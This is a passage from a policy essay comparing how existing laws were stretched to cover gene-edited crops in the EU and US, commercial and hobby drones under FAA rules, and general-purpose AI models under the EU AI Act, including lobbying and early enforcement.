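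Directive 2001/18 replaced the old law in 2001. It limited consents to ten years, required companies to monitor their products after sale, and adopted the precautionary principle, under which a government may act against a serious risk before the science is settled. Approvals resumed in 2004, but mostly for imports. Governments still disagreed about cultivation, and in 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban it for reasons other than safety, which more than half did. Farmers in the EU, mainly in Spain, still grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize first approved in 1998.

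### The 2018 ruling and the reform

It was unclear whether the directives' exemption for mutation breeding covered gene editing, which usually causes a mutation without adding foreign DNA. The Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, and eight other groups argued in a French court that it did not, and the court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court agreed with them on 25 July 2018. It held that the exemption applied only to methods with a long safety record, which left gene-edited plants under the full rules. That is a reasonable reading of a precautionary law, but the result was odd. A breeder could irradiate seeds, cause thousands of unknown mutations and sell the best plant without a risk assessment under the directive. If the breeder instead used CRISPR to make one known change, the plant needed full authorisation, even if it had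 the same useful mutation.

The EU has since changed the law. The European Commission studied the problem at the request of national governments and proposed a reform in July 2023. Parliament and the Council, which represents those governments, reached a provisional deal in December 2025 and adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until it begins to apply on 17 July 2028. The Commission still has to write the detailed requirements for applications.

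The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutation, or by adding genes from plants that breeders could have used in an ordinary cross, and sorts them into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once authorities verify this, the plants are exempt from the rules on engineered organisms, according to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

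Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes this as a shift from judging plants by how they were made to judging them by their genetics. The shift is only partial, because a plant must still come from one of the listed techniques to qualify. Counting genetic changes is also a rough way to measure hazard, since a single change can matter more than ten others. Parliament did add a test based on what the plant does, by excluding from category 1 any plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or make insecticides.

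| Plant | US plant-pest rules, late 2026 | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop with a bacterial gene, made with *Agrobacterium* | Regulated until a petition succeeds | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |
| Scotts' bluegrass | Not regulated | Full authorisation | Full authorisation |
| Plant with one small edit and no foreign DNA | Usually not regulated | Full authorisation | Exempt once verified |
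| The same, but edited to tolerate a herbicide | Usually not regulated | Full authorisation | Category 2 authorisation |
| Plant from seeds exposed to radiation | Not regulated | Exempt | Exempt |

The reform does not cover gene-edited farm animals or microbes (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*). These remain under the 2001 directive, and changing that would take another law.

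### What industry and its opponents asked for

Some American biotechnology executives supported or accepted regulation. In January 2001 *The New York Times* reported that Monsanto executives had visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986 to ask the government to regulate their industry. The company had no engineered crops on the market yet, and its executives thought federal oversight would reassure the public. Godown's remarks in 1989 support the report. He said products would not succeed unless a government body gave "its imprimatur, after an arms-length review and analysis". Another executive on the panel, David Glass of Biotechnica Agriculture, accepted regulation as necessary but wanted it to become more routine for small field tests.

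According to the same newspaper report, Monsanto changed its strategy in the early 1990s under new managers who wanted to reach the market faster. In 1992 the FDA decided that most foods from engineered crops needed no special approval and set up voluntary consultations instead. The reporters concluded that the industry largely got the rules it asked for, both when it wanted more regulation and later when it wanted less.

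This looks more like capture than anything in the fusion or recombinant DNA cases, but the evidence is mixed. Companies helped keep Congress from writing a new statute, but later evidence has supported the lighter food rules. In 2016 the National Academies reviewed the research and found no sound evidence that engineered foods had been worse for people's health than conventional ones.

Companies did not always get their way either. Two trade groups, for seed companies and for biotechnology companies, joined the lawsuit to defend the SECURE rule and lost most of what they were defending. The old system is also hardest on newcomers. The White House acknowledged in *Modernizing the Regulatory System* that uncertainty about which agency was responsible and how long the process would take had made it harder for small companies and universities to get through it. A large seed company can wait more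 easily, so it has less reason to fight for reform, though the big companies' trade groups did support the 2020 reform.

In Europe, the opponents were at least as effective as the industry. They could win by persuading national governments, supermarkets or a court, and at different times they persuaded all three. Farmers were on both sides. The Confédération paysanne won the 2018 case, but Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that Copa and Cogeca, which represent Europe's main farm organisations and co-operatives, called the 2026 reform a "landmark decision". Much of the food business also welcomed the reform. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) counts 30 organisations that welcomed the vote.

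Opponents said that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders", in a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). Patents were one of the main disputes, because breeders can freely cross ordinary varieties but might need a licence to use an edited one. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) says the law allows patents with safeguards for farmers' access. A safety review would not settle the patent dispute, which is about who profits from the crops.

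### Which choice aged worse?

Europe's choice turned out much worse than America's, judged by the crops that farmers could grow. More than 90% of American maize, soya and cotton is now engineered, while European farmers have had one engineered maize. Europe gained little safety in exchange. It imports large amounts of engineered soya for animal feed, so engineered crops still enter its food chain.

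The process-based trigger is only partly to blame for Europe's losses. European safety assessors cleared crops that governments then refused to support, and mad cow disease had damaged public trust in official assurances just as the first engineered soya arrived. Europe would have lost much less with the same trigger and a working approval system. It lost so much because the law both covered every engineered crop, including harmless ones, and gave governments repeated opportunities to block each one.

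The American choice held up less well as a way of deciding what to review. It led regulators to review harmless plants and miss others that deserved review. Mellon had also warned in 1989 that herbicide-tolerant maize might be harmless in itself but encourage farmers to use more herbicide. American farmers came to rely heavily on glyphosate, and weeds that resist it are now a widespread and expensive problem. A test for plant pests could not identify that risk. Still, these drawbacks are probably smaller than those of Europe's approach, and a weed problem caused by overusing one chemical is partly a matter for pesticide law.

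The two systems also differed in how easily people could correct them. The EU rewrote its law within eight years of the 2018 ruling, even though a statute should be harder to change than an agency's rule. USDA has been trying to replace its trigger since 2004 and is back to the original one. The agency made smaller changes more easily, amending its rules six times between 1988 and 2005, mostly to lighten the burden on developers. American companies therefore got relief even though the trigger stayed the same. European developers waited 36 years for a comparable change and will wait two more before they can use it.

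Congress could have ended the American deadlock by writing a new trigger into law. *A call for congressional action* (2025) notes that calls for substantial changes have gone largely unanswered for almost 40 years. The administration relied on existing laws in 1986 partly because this was quicker than passing a new one, and the framework then worked well enough that Congress never felt much pressure to replace it.

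Overall, Europe's choice looks worse in hindsight, because its farmers gave up large benefits to avoid health risks that have not appeared in three decades of use elsewhere. But if one of the new crops had been seriously harmful, Europe's law would probably have kept it out of the fields. USDA might not have reviewed it at all if its developer had avoided using DNA from a plant pest.

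## Drones: small machines under aviation law

American officials fitted drones into an existing law too, and the outcome depended on the word "aircraft". In 1958 Congress defined an aircraft as any contrivance, "now known or hereafter invented", that people use or design for flight. A two-pound quadcopter fits that definition as well as an airliner does. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied the definition to drones, their operators would need licences and certificates meant for people who fly in cockpits, but otherwise the agency would have almost no power over drones.

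### From advice to a ban

For decades the FAA let model aeroplane hobbyists regulate themselves. It published voluntary standards in a 1981 advisory circular, asking hobbyists to stay below 400 feet, avoid noise-sensitive places such as schools and hospitals, and keep away from spectators until they had tested the model.

By 2007 some businesses were also relying on the 1981 circular. The FAA's policy notice *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) ended this by requiring specific authority for every unmanned flight. Hobbyists could still use the circular, and government bodies could apply for permission. A business needed an airworthiness certificate, which shows that an aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA was issuing only experimental certificates for civil drones, of which it had issued five, and their holders could not fly for pay.

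The FAA presented the notice as a clarification, but it amounted to a ban on commercial drones. Whether an operator needed a certificate depended on the purpose of the flight. Under the circular, a farmer could fly a model plane over his maize for fun, but he needed a certificate to fly the same plane to look for diseased plants.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, had been pressing the FAA to keep unregulated drones out of navigable airspace, according to its *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007). The association warned its members of "a potential three-dimensional minefield".

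In the same notice, the FAA said it was studying a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, and that these drones might not need an airworthiness certificate. The idea was sensible, but the agency took nine years to carry it out.

### What the word brought with it

The FAA later described this regulatory burden in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the rule that replaced most of it. By statute, the owner of a civil aircraft must register it and get an airworthiness certificate, and the person flying it needs a pilot certificate. Anyone flying for pay needed a commercial certificate, which required 250 hours of flight time and a medical examination.

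Pilot training was little help with drones. Student pilots learned to fly an aeroplane from inside it, but not what to do when the radio link to a drone fails. A rule from 1968 also required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. Its drafters had in mind someone looking out of a cockpit window, so a drone operator on the ground could not comply with it. The FAA also noted that a typical private aeroplane weighs between 1,300 and 6,000 pounds, while a small drone weighs less than 55.

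The FAA could fix some of this alone. For instance, it could design an easier pilot certificate, because the statute requires a certificate but leaves much of its content to the agency. It could not normally drop the airworthiness certificate, which Congress had made compulsory.

### The Pirker case

In October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam model plane with a camera around the University of Virginia to photograph the campus for a client. According to the FAA, he flew it through a tunnel with cars in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency fined him $10,000 for operating an aircraft in a "careless or reckless manner".

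The FAA did not charge Pirker with flying commercially without a certificate. His lawyers replied that what he flew was not an aircraft. The law firm Kramer Levin argued in the *Respondent's Reply Brief* (2014) that the FAA had confirmed for three decades that it did not regulate model aircraft.

Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge, agreed and dismissed the case on 6 March 2014. He thought the FAA had distinguished model aircraft from aircraft in its 1981 circular and its 2007 notice. He wrote that, on the agency's reading, someone could face federal penalties for flying a paper plane or a toy balsa glider.

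The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears challenges to FAA penalties. In November the board reversed the dismissal in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), relying mainly on the plain words of the definition, under which an aircraft is any device "used for flight in the air", with or without a pilot on board. The 1981 circular showed at most that the FAA had chosen not to enforce some rules against hobbyists. Pirker had also presented an internal FAA memorandum from 2001 advising that the rules did not cover model aircraft, but its author was not responsible for enforcement.

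The definition of "aircraft" mattered so much because the FAA's safety powers largely depend on it. If Geraghty's decision had stood, the agency might have been unable to punish someone for flying a camera plane at a pedestrian. But once the plane counted as an aircraft, the certificate requirements also applied to it.

The board had a good answer to the paper plane objection. FAA rules already treated kites, moored balloons and unmanned rockets as aircraft but put them under a short set of limits of their own, though nobody had yet written similar rules for drones. The existing rules were close to what Charles Elkins had suggested for engineered organisms, which was to cover them broadly and regulate the harmless ones lightly.

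The board sent the case back for a hearing on what Pirker had done. The hearing never took place, because he settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting he had broken any rule.

### The hobbyists' exemption

Hobbyists had meanwhile gone to Congress. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), which charters about 2,400 flying clubs, knew that the FAA was drafting rules for small drones and feared the rules would cover its members. In February 2011 Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma got an exemption into the Senate's aviation bill. The AMA argued in its press release *AMA Works to Amend Reauthorization Bill Providing Relief for Model Aviation* that hobby flying differed from commercial flying and had been safe for more than 75 years.

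The exemption became section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed on 14 February 2012. It provided that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown for fun, if certain conditions were met. The aircraft had to give way to crewed aircraft, and it could weigh more than 55 pounds only if a hobby organisation had certified it. Its operator had to follow the safety guidelines of a "nationwide community-based organization" and fly within that organisation's programme. An explanation printed with the text in the academy's magazine, *Model Aviation* (2012), describes such an organisation as a membership association that represents aeromodellers and speaks for them to the government, which closely fits the academy.

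In *Senate joins House in passing FAA bill, exemption for aeromodeling* (2012), the academy credited its win to Inhofe and the 90,000 letters its members had sent to Congress the year before. It did not get everything, since the final version left out flights for academic purposes, which the 2011 version had covered.

The academy's safety record was a good reason to leave its clubs alone. Its members flew in defined areas, away from people and property. But cheap camera drones were about to reach many people who had never joined a club. The academy had 143,000 members in 2012, and by late 2016 the FAA had received more than 500,000 drone registrations. Some came from businesses, but most of the new hobbyists were probably not members. Congress had based a permanent rule on evidence about the academy's members, and the rule soon affected a much larger group.

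### How the exemption undid registration

The FAA started requiring registration in December 2015, after reports of drones near aircraft rose sharply. Owners of small drones had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and put an identification number on each machine. The penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued over the registration requirement without a lawyer and won in May 2017. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in *Taylor v. Huerta*, "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler" (Kavanaugh, 2017). The requirement was a rule about model aircraft, and Congress had prohibited such rules.

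The FAA argued that it was only starting to enforce an existing requirement against hobbyists, since an old statute requires every aircraft to be registered and the agency had established in the Pirker case that a model plane is an aircraft. Kavanaugh answered that the FAA had created a new process, with new fees and penalties, for people who had never had to register before. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety. He accepted that it might, but said this could not override the statutory ban on new rules for model aircraft, which Congress was free to repeal.

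Kavanaugh's opinion doesn't discuss whether hobbyists had to follow club guidelines to qualify for the exemption. The court struck down registration for all model aircraft, so hobbyists who didn't follow those guidelines no longer had to register either.

Congress restored registration less than seven months after the ruling, in a defence spending authorisation. The exemption took longer to remove. The academy had defended it for years, and reported in *Special Rule for Model Aircraft Remains Intact* (2016) that it had "aggressively engaged" both houses to keep the exemption in a short-term aviation law. By 2018 commercial drone companies wanted the exemption repealed, partly because it was an obstacle to a rule requiring drones to broadcast their identity. Congress repealed it that October. Hobbyists still don't need a pilot certificate, but they have to register, pass a short online test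 and get permission to fly near many airports.

The exemption is a clear case of lock-in by statute. It lasted more than six and a half years, through a boom in the drones it covered. In 2016 the FAA stated that recreational and commercial flights posed the same risk, but it could not act on that view. The agency also could not settle what the exemption meant. It published an interpretation in June 2014, received more than 33,000 comments, and was still reviewing them four years later, according to a 2018 D.C. Circuit ruling.

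Congress restored registration quickly by its own standards, helped by its annual defence bill and by the specific gap the court's decision had left. No court decision forced anyone to reconsider the rest of the exemption. The 2012 Act could have included a clause for reopening the exemption, such as a review once the number of hobby drones passed a stated level, but the academy wanted lasting protection.

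### Exemptions one at a time

Section 333 of the same 2012 Act offered businesses a possible exemption. The Transportation Department could decide that certain drones were safe enough to fly without an airworthiness certificate, a power the FAA had lacked.

The agency granted exemptions slowly at first. The first went to six film and production companies in September 2014 (AINonline, 2016), more than two and a half years after the Act and seven and a half years after the 2007 notice. Some applications took up to 215 days. In April 2015 the agency began approving requests in batches if they resembled earlier ones, and monthly approvals rose from 34 in March to 314 in May. The FAA's list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, eventually reached 5,541 entries.

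Most of the exemptions were for ordinary work. The drone industry's trade association analysed the first 3,136 and found that 2,557 covered aerial photography and 1,969 covered real estate, with many covering both (General Aviation News, 2016). Holders still needed a pilot certificate, because section 333 did not let the department waive that requirement.

In *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA approved operators based on their own paperwork, without verifying that they could meet the conditions of their approval or even understood them. Some operators flew without the required pilot certificate. The FAA often did not know where operators were flying because the only address it had was that of the lawyer who filed the application. One office received reports that an operator was regularly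 flying at night, which its exemption prohibited, but did not pass them to field staff until an inspector asked four months later.

Small businesses therefore had to wait, find a licensed pilot and sometimes hire a lawyer, and this did little to protect the public. Fixed rules and a test would have been cheaper for operators and probably safer.

### Part 107

The FAA proposed its rules for small drones, known as Part 107, in February 2015 and published the final version in June 2016. Under Part 107, a business can fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds without an airworthiness certificate. The operator has to pass a written test, which the FAA estimated would cost about $150 in total. As first published, the rules allowed flights only in daylight or twilight, at up to 400 feet and 100 miles an hour, and within the operator's sight. Drones could not fly over bystanders. The FAA can waive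 most of these limits for an operator who shows that a flight would be safe.

The choice of section 333 as legal authority mattered because it let the FAA drop the airworthiness certificate. Congress had also told the agency, in section 332, to write a general rule for small drones, but that section gave it no such power. The FAA would have had to require a certificate even for a wedding photographer's drone. Matternet, a drone delivery company, argued that Congress had given the FAA a "blank slate" and that the old aviation statutes did not apply to drones. The FAA rejected this argument, citing the Pirker decision.

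Part 107 was popular from the start. McNabb (2016) reports in *Part 107* that the FAA got over 12,000 applications in two weeks, more than twice the number of exemptions it had granted in two years. The comparison is rough, since one company's exemption could cover several pilots. By the mid-2020s more than 400,000 people had qualified.

The FAA estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of between $733 million and $9 billion over five years, or roughly $150 million to $1.8 billion a year. The range is wide because the agency used two very different forecasts of drone sales. The annual figures are a rough estimate of what each of the last years of delay cost. A year's delay in 2008 would have cost much less because there were fewer useful drones to fly.

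The aviation officials who drafted the rule dealt at length with collisions and falling drones but treated privacy as outside its scope.

### Who got what they asked for

The FAA received more than 4,600 comments on Part 107. In the final rule, it responded to many of the commenters by name, so readers can compare what they requested with what the FAA adopted.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
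| Academy of Model Aeronautics | Exempt hobbyists from FAA rules | Granted by Congress in 2012, repealed in 2018 |
| Academy of Model Aeronautics | Narrow the ban on endangering other aircraft | Refused |
| Airlines' trade group and transport unions | Regulate hobbyists more | Barred by section 336 in 2016, largely granted in 2018 |
| DJI, a Chinese drone maker | Looser rules for hobbyists who don't qualify under section 336 | Refused |
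| Google | Issue the rule quickly and allow case-by-case departures from it | Granted |
| Amazon | Allow paid deliveries without an air-carrier certificate | Granted only within sight and within one state |
| Air Line Pilots Association | No paid deliveries until drones have a safety record | Mostly granted |
| Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations | One system for drones of all sizes, with no lower level of safety | Refused |

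The results don't suggest that any one group controlled the agency. Amazon wanted looser rules than it got, and airline pilots wanted stricter ones. The FAA mostly sided with those who wanted to permit low-risk flights immediately and leave the harder cases for later. Its stated principle was that safety depends on how and where a drone flies, regardless of the flight's purpose. It used this principle to refuse special treatment for ski resorts, universities, and hobbyists not covered by section 336.

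The academy was by far the most successful, because it went to Congress before the FAA proposed anything. This resembles regulatory capture, except that the academy persuaded legislators rather than the regulator, and its members were hobbyists with little money at stake. It also distanced itself from drone fliers outside its programme. When the board ruled on Pirker, the academy stressed in *NTSB Rules on the Pirker Case* (2014) that he had not been flying under its safety rules.

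### What the safety figures show

The inspector general counted 238 reported drone sightings in 2014 and more than 1,100 in 2015. About 71% of the reports put the drone at or above 400 feet, the usual ceiling, and 21% put it within 500 feet of an aircraft.

These numbers are weak evidence of how dangerous drones were. The reports came mainly from pilots, who spend most of their time above 400 feet and so mostly see the drones that break the limit. Pilots may also have reported more because drones were in the news, and they were reporting sightings, not collisions. On the other hand, small drones don't show up on the FAA's radar, so nobody could count the ones that pilots missed. In 2016 the FAA did not yet know what would happen if a jet engine sucked in a drone. It had allowed drones to fly before measuring this hazard, one of the main ones, though it kept them low and within sight to limit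 the risk.

Collisions have happened but seem to be rare. In September 2017 a hobbyist near New York flew a drone out of his sight, and it hit an Army helicopter. The helicopter landed safely, and investigators traced the owner through a piece of the drone lodged in it. In January 2025 another drone punched a hole in the wing of a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service during a major fire. Neither operator was flying for a business. Two cases can't prove that hobbyists are the greater danger, but they fit the FAA's view that regulating only the people who flew for money made little sense.

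### Beyond the operator's sight

Part 107 was of limited use for deliveries because it required drones to stay in sight, so they could not go far. The FAA could waive that limit for inspections and surveys, but it ruled out waivers for carrying other people's goods for pay. Wing, a sister company of Google, therefore obtained an air-carrier certificate in 2019, the kind of approval cargo airlines hold. UPS did the same that year, and Amazon followed in 2020. Classifying drones as aircraft was still causing problems more than a decade after the 2007 notice.

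In 2024 Congress ordered the FAA to write rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and to propose them within four months. The agency published its proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025, almost a year late. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that a design meets accepted standards, and the company running the flights would take on much of the responsibility that now falls on an individual pilot.

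The final rule was due within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. On 3 December it was still under review at the White House's regulatory office, which had held it since 10 July (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Industry officials don't expect the rule to settle everything, but see it as a starting point for flying on a commercial scale, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*. Meanwhile, the FAA is running a new programme to study drones at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

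The main dispute is over who gives way. A drone must always yield to other aircraft under Part 107, but the proposal would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone. The proposal makes exceptions around airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. The FAA reopened this question for comment in January 2026. Ryan notes that congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

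The proposal makes practical sense because a drone can detect a broadcast signal far more easily than it can spot a small plane. But it would shift some of the burden of avoiding collisions from drone companies to private pilots, who had asked the FAA in 2007 to keep unregulated drones out of their way. Under Part 108, some of those pilots would have to buy a transmitter or give way to drones.

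## The EU AI Act: product-safety law extended to general-purpose models

The European Union wrote a new statute for AI, as it had for engineered crops, but based its design on older laws for products such as toys and lifts. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament and the national governments were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. The draft had no clear place for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, so Parliament and the governments added a chapter on general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

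### Why the Commission started from product safety

The EU has regulated many products in much the same way since the 1980s. A law states what a product must achieve, for instance that a lift must not fall, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The law presumes that a manufacturer who follows the standards has complied. The manufacturer checks the product, or pays an outside body to check it if the product is riskier, and can then sell it in every member state. National inspectors look for unsafe products already on sale.

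This system was attractive for regulating AI because the EU has broad powers to harmonise the rules of its single market, and companies already knew how the product laws worked. Manufacturers were also starting to put AI into products that these laws covered, such as medical devices.

Product-safety law depends on knowing what a product is for. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) therefore sorted the risks of "specific uses of AI" into four levels. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. The high-risk level covered AI that keeps certain regulated products safe, along with a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. Providers of these systems would have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Providers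 of ordinary chatbots would only have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, and providers of spam filters would have no new duties.

A system's "intended purpose", as stated by its provider, triggered the rules. This makes sense for a program that sorts job applications, because the harm comes from rejecting people unfairly, and the same statistical method is harmless in a spam filter.

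### A product without a purpose

In 2021 OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, a model that could sort job applications, write poems or summarise contracts. OpenAI did not intend it for any one of these tasks. Under the draft, a small company that built an application sorter on GPT-3 would have been the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for documenting training data that only OpenAI had seen. OpenAI would have had few or no duties as long as it did not market the model for a listed use. Some hazards, such as helping a criminal write malware, fell outside the listed uses.

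Governments noticed this gap before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed an article that left most general-purpose AI outside the Act. By 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the Council instead wanted general-purpose systems to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use them in high-risk ways. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith.

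ChatGPT made the gap much harder to ignore and changed how legislators tried to fill it. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products, regardless of how the models were used. In December the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Developers of all general-purpose models would have documentation and copyright duties, and developers of the most powerful ones would also have safety duties. The Act now has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them.

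### How the Act picks out the most powerful models

The safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, an unofficial copy of part of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely through the products that use the model. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

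High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. Read literally, this is a relative test, so an older model could drop out of the category as the best models improve, without becoming less dangerous.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act starts with a presumption based on training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or about a month's work for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company that plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of learning that the model will cross this threshold, according to *Article 52*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision and its explanatory notes. The deadline may fall well before training ends.

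The company can contest the presumption, but it has to show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If it fails, it must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

If a second company gets the same capabilities from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption does not apply. The Commission can still designate the model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It considers the model's size, training data, compute, test results and number of users. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Act therefore backs up a process-based presumption about training compute with a product-based test of what the model can do.

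The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model above it cost tens of millions of euros at the time. When negotiators agreed on the threshold, it probably covered only two or three models.

The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter writes its own safety framework, decides which risks it considers acceptable and explains its decisions to the AI Office. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show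 that it complies in some other way.

### What can change without a new law

The Commission can change much of this through delegated acts, which are rules that a statute empowers it to make. *Article 51* requires it to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

| Part of the Act | How it can change |
|---|---|
| The 10^25 FLOP threshold | Delegated act |
| Criteria for designating models | Delegated act |
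| Details of the required documentation | Delegated act |
| High-risk uses within the areas already listed | Delegated act |
| Whether a particular model has systemic risk | Commission decision |
| Code of practice | Redrafting, which the AI Office organises |
| New areas of high-risk use | New legislation |
| Definition of a general-purpose model | New legislation |
| Developers' basic duties, maximum fines and starting dates | New legislation |

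Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Otherwise, that power lasts until August 2029 and then renews automatically every five years.

The Act says the Commission "shall" change the threshold when necessary, but lets the Commission decide when that is. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, although developers had released many more models above it by then.

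The Act also has fixed review dates, which the NRC's clause on fusion lacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must review the bans and the high-risk list every year, the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and the whole Act by August 2029. These reviews are useful opportunities to reopen the Act, but the Commission only has to produce a report. It decides whether to propose amendments, and none of the reviews has to cover whether training compute is still a good trigger.

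### Who asked for what

OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft Act in September 2022, before it released ChatGPT. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and published it the following June. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses, and asked legislators not to place general-purpose AI in that category by default. It also opposed an amendment that would have made AI high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, because it thought labelling would be enough.

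The paper embarrassed OpenAI because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent that spring calling for AI regulation. But he had asked for licences for the most powerful models, which is consistent with opposing high-risk status for every general-purpose product.

France, Germany and Italy made a more serious attempt to keep models out of the Act. In November 2023, a few weeks before the final negotiations, they circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and argued that the risk came from how people used AI.

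France and Germany each had a company to protect, while Italy had none of similar prominence. Mistral was founded in Paris that spring, and Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding, partly from Bosch and SAP.

Mistral probably influenced the French position. In 2022, before the company existed, France chaired the Council and drafted requirements for general-purpose systems. The change may also have come from a broader shift after ChatGPT, when many governments began to see AI as an economic race. The companies proved a poor basis for permanent rules. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft less than three months after the deal, and Aleph Alpha stopped trying to compete on the largest models in 2024.

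Civil-society groups argued for stricter rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a brief signed by more than 50 researchers and organisations. The signatories wanted developers to have duties from the start of development, and they objected to letting a company escape responsibility with a disclaimer, as the Council's text would have allowed.

Companies lobbied again after the Act became law. In July 2025, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models.

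| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | No high-risk status by default for general-purpose AI | Granted, but models got duties of their own |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Label realistic AI content instead of calling it high-risk | Granted |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | Codes of conduct instead of binding duties for models | Refused, though a code helps developers comply |
| France, Germany and Italy, 2023 | No penalties at first | Granted for one year |
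| AI Now and co-signatories, 2023 | Duties for developers, with no escape by disclaimer | Granted for models on the market |
| AI Now and co-signatories, 2023 | Duties from the start of development | Granted in part |
| European chief executives, 2025 | Two-year pause | 12 to 16 months for high-risk rules, none for models |

OpenAI got the exemption it wanted in 2022, though the law still regulates models. The exemption was probably the better design, because a rule that a person must be able to overrule the system makes sense for a loan decision but is hard to apply to a model that nobody has yet put to a particular use.

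The three governments did not win the main argument, but they got some of the details they wanted. Developers who publish their models for anyone to use and modify are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. This helped Mistral, whose first models were free to download. The compute threshold was also high enough to exclude everything Mistral had released by the time of the deal.

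### Enforcement begins

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

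In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from three policy groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted officials to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results.

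That would take more people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus

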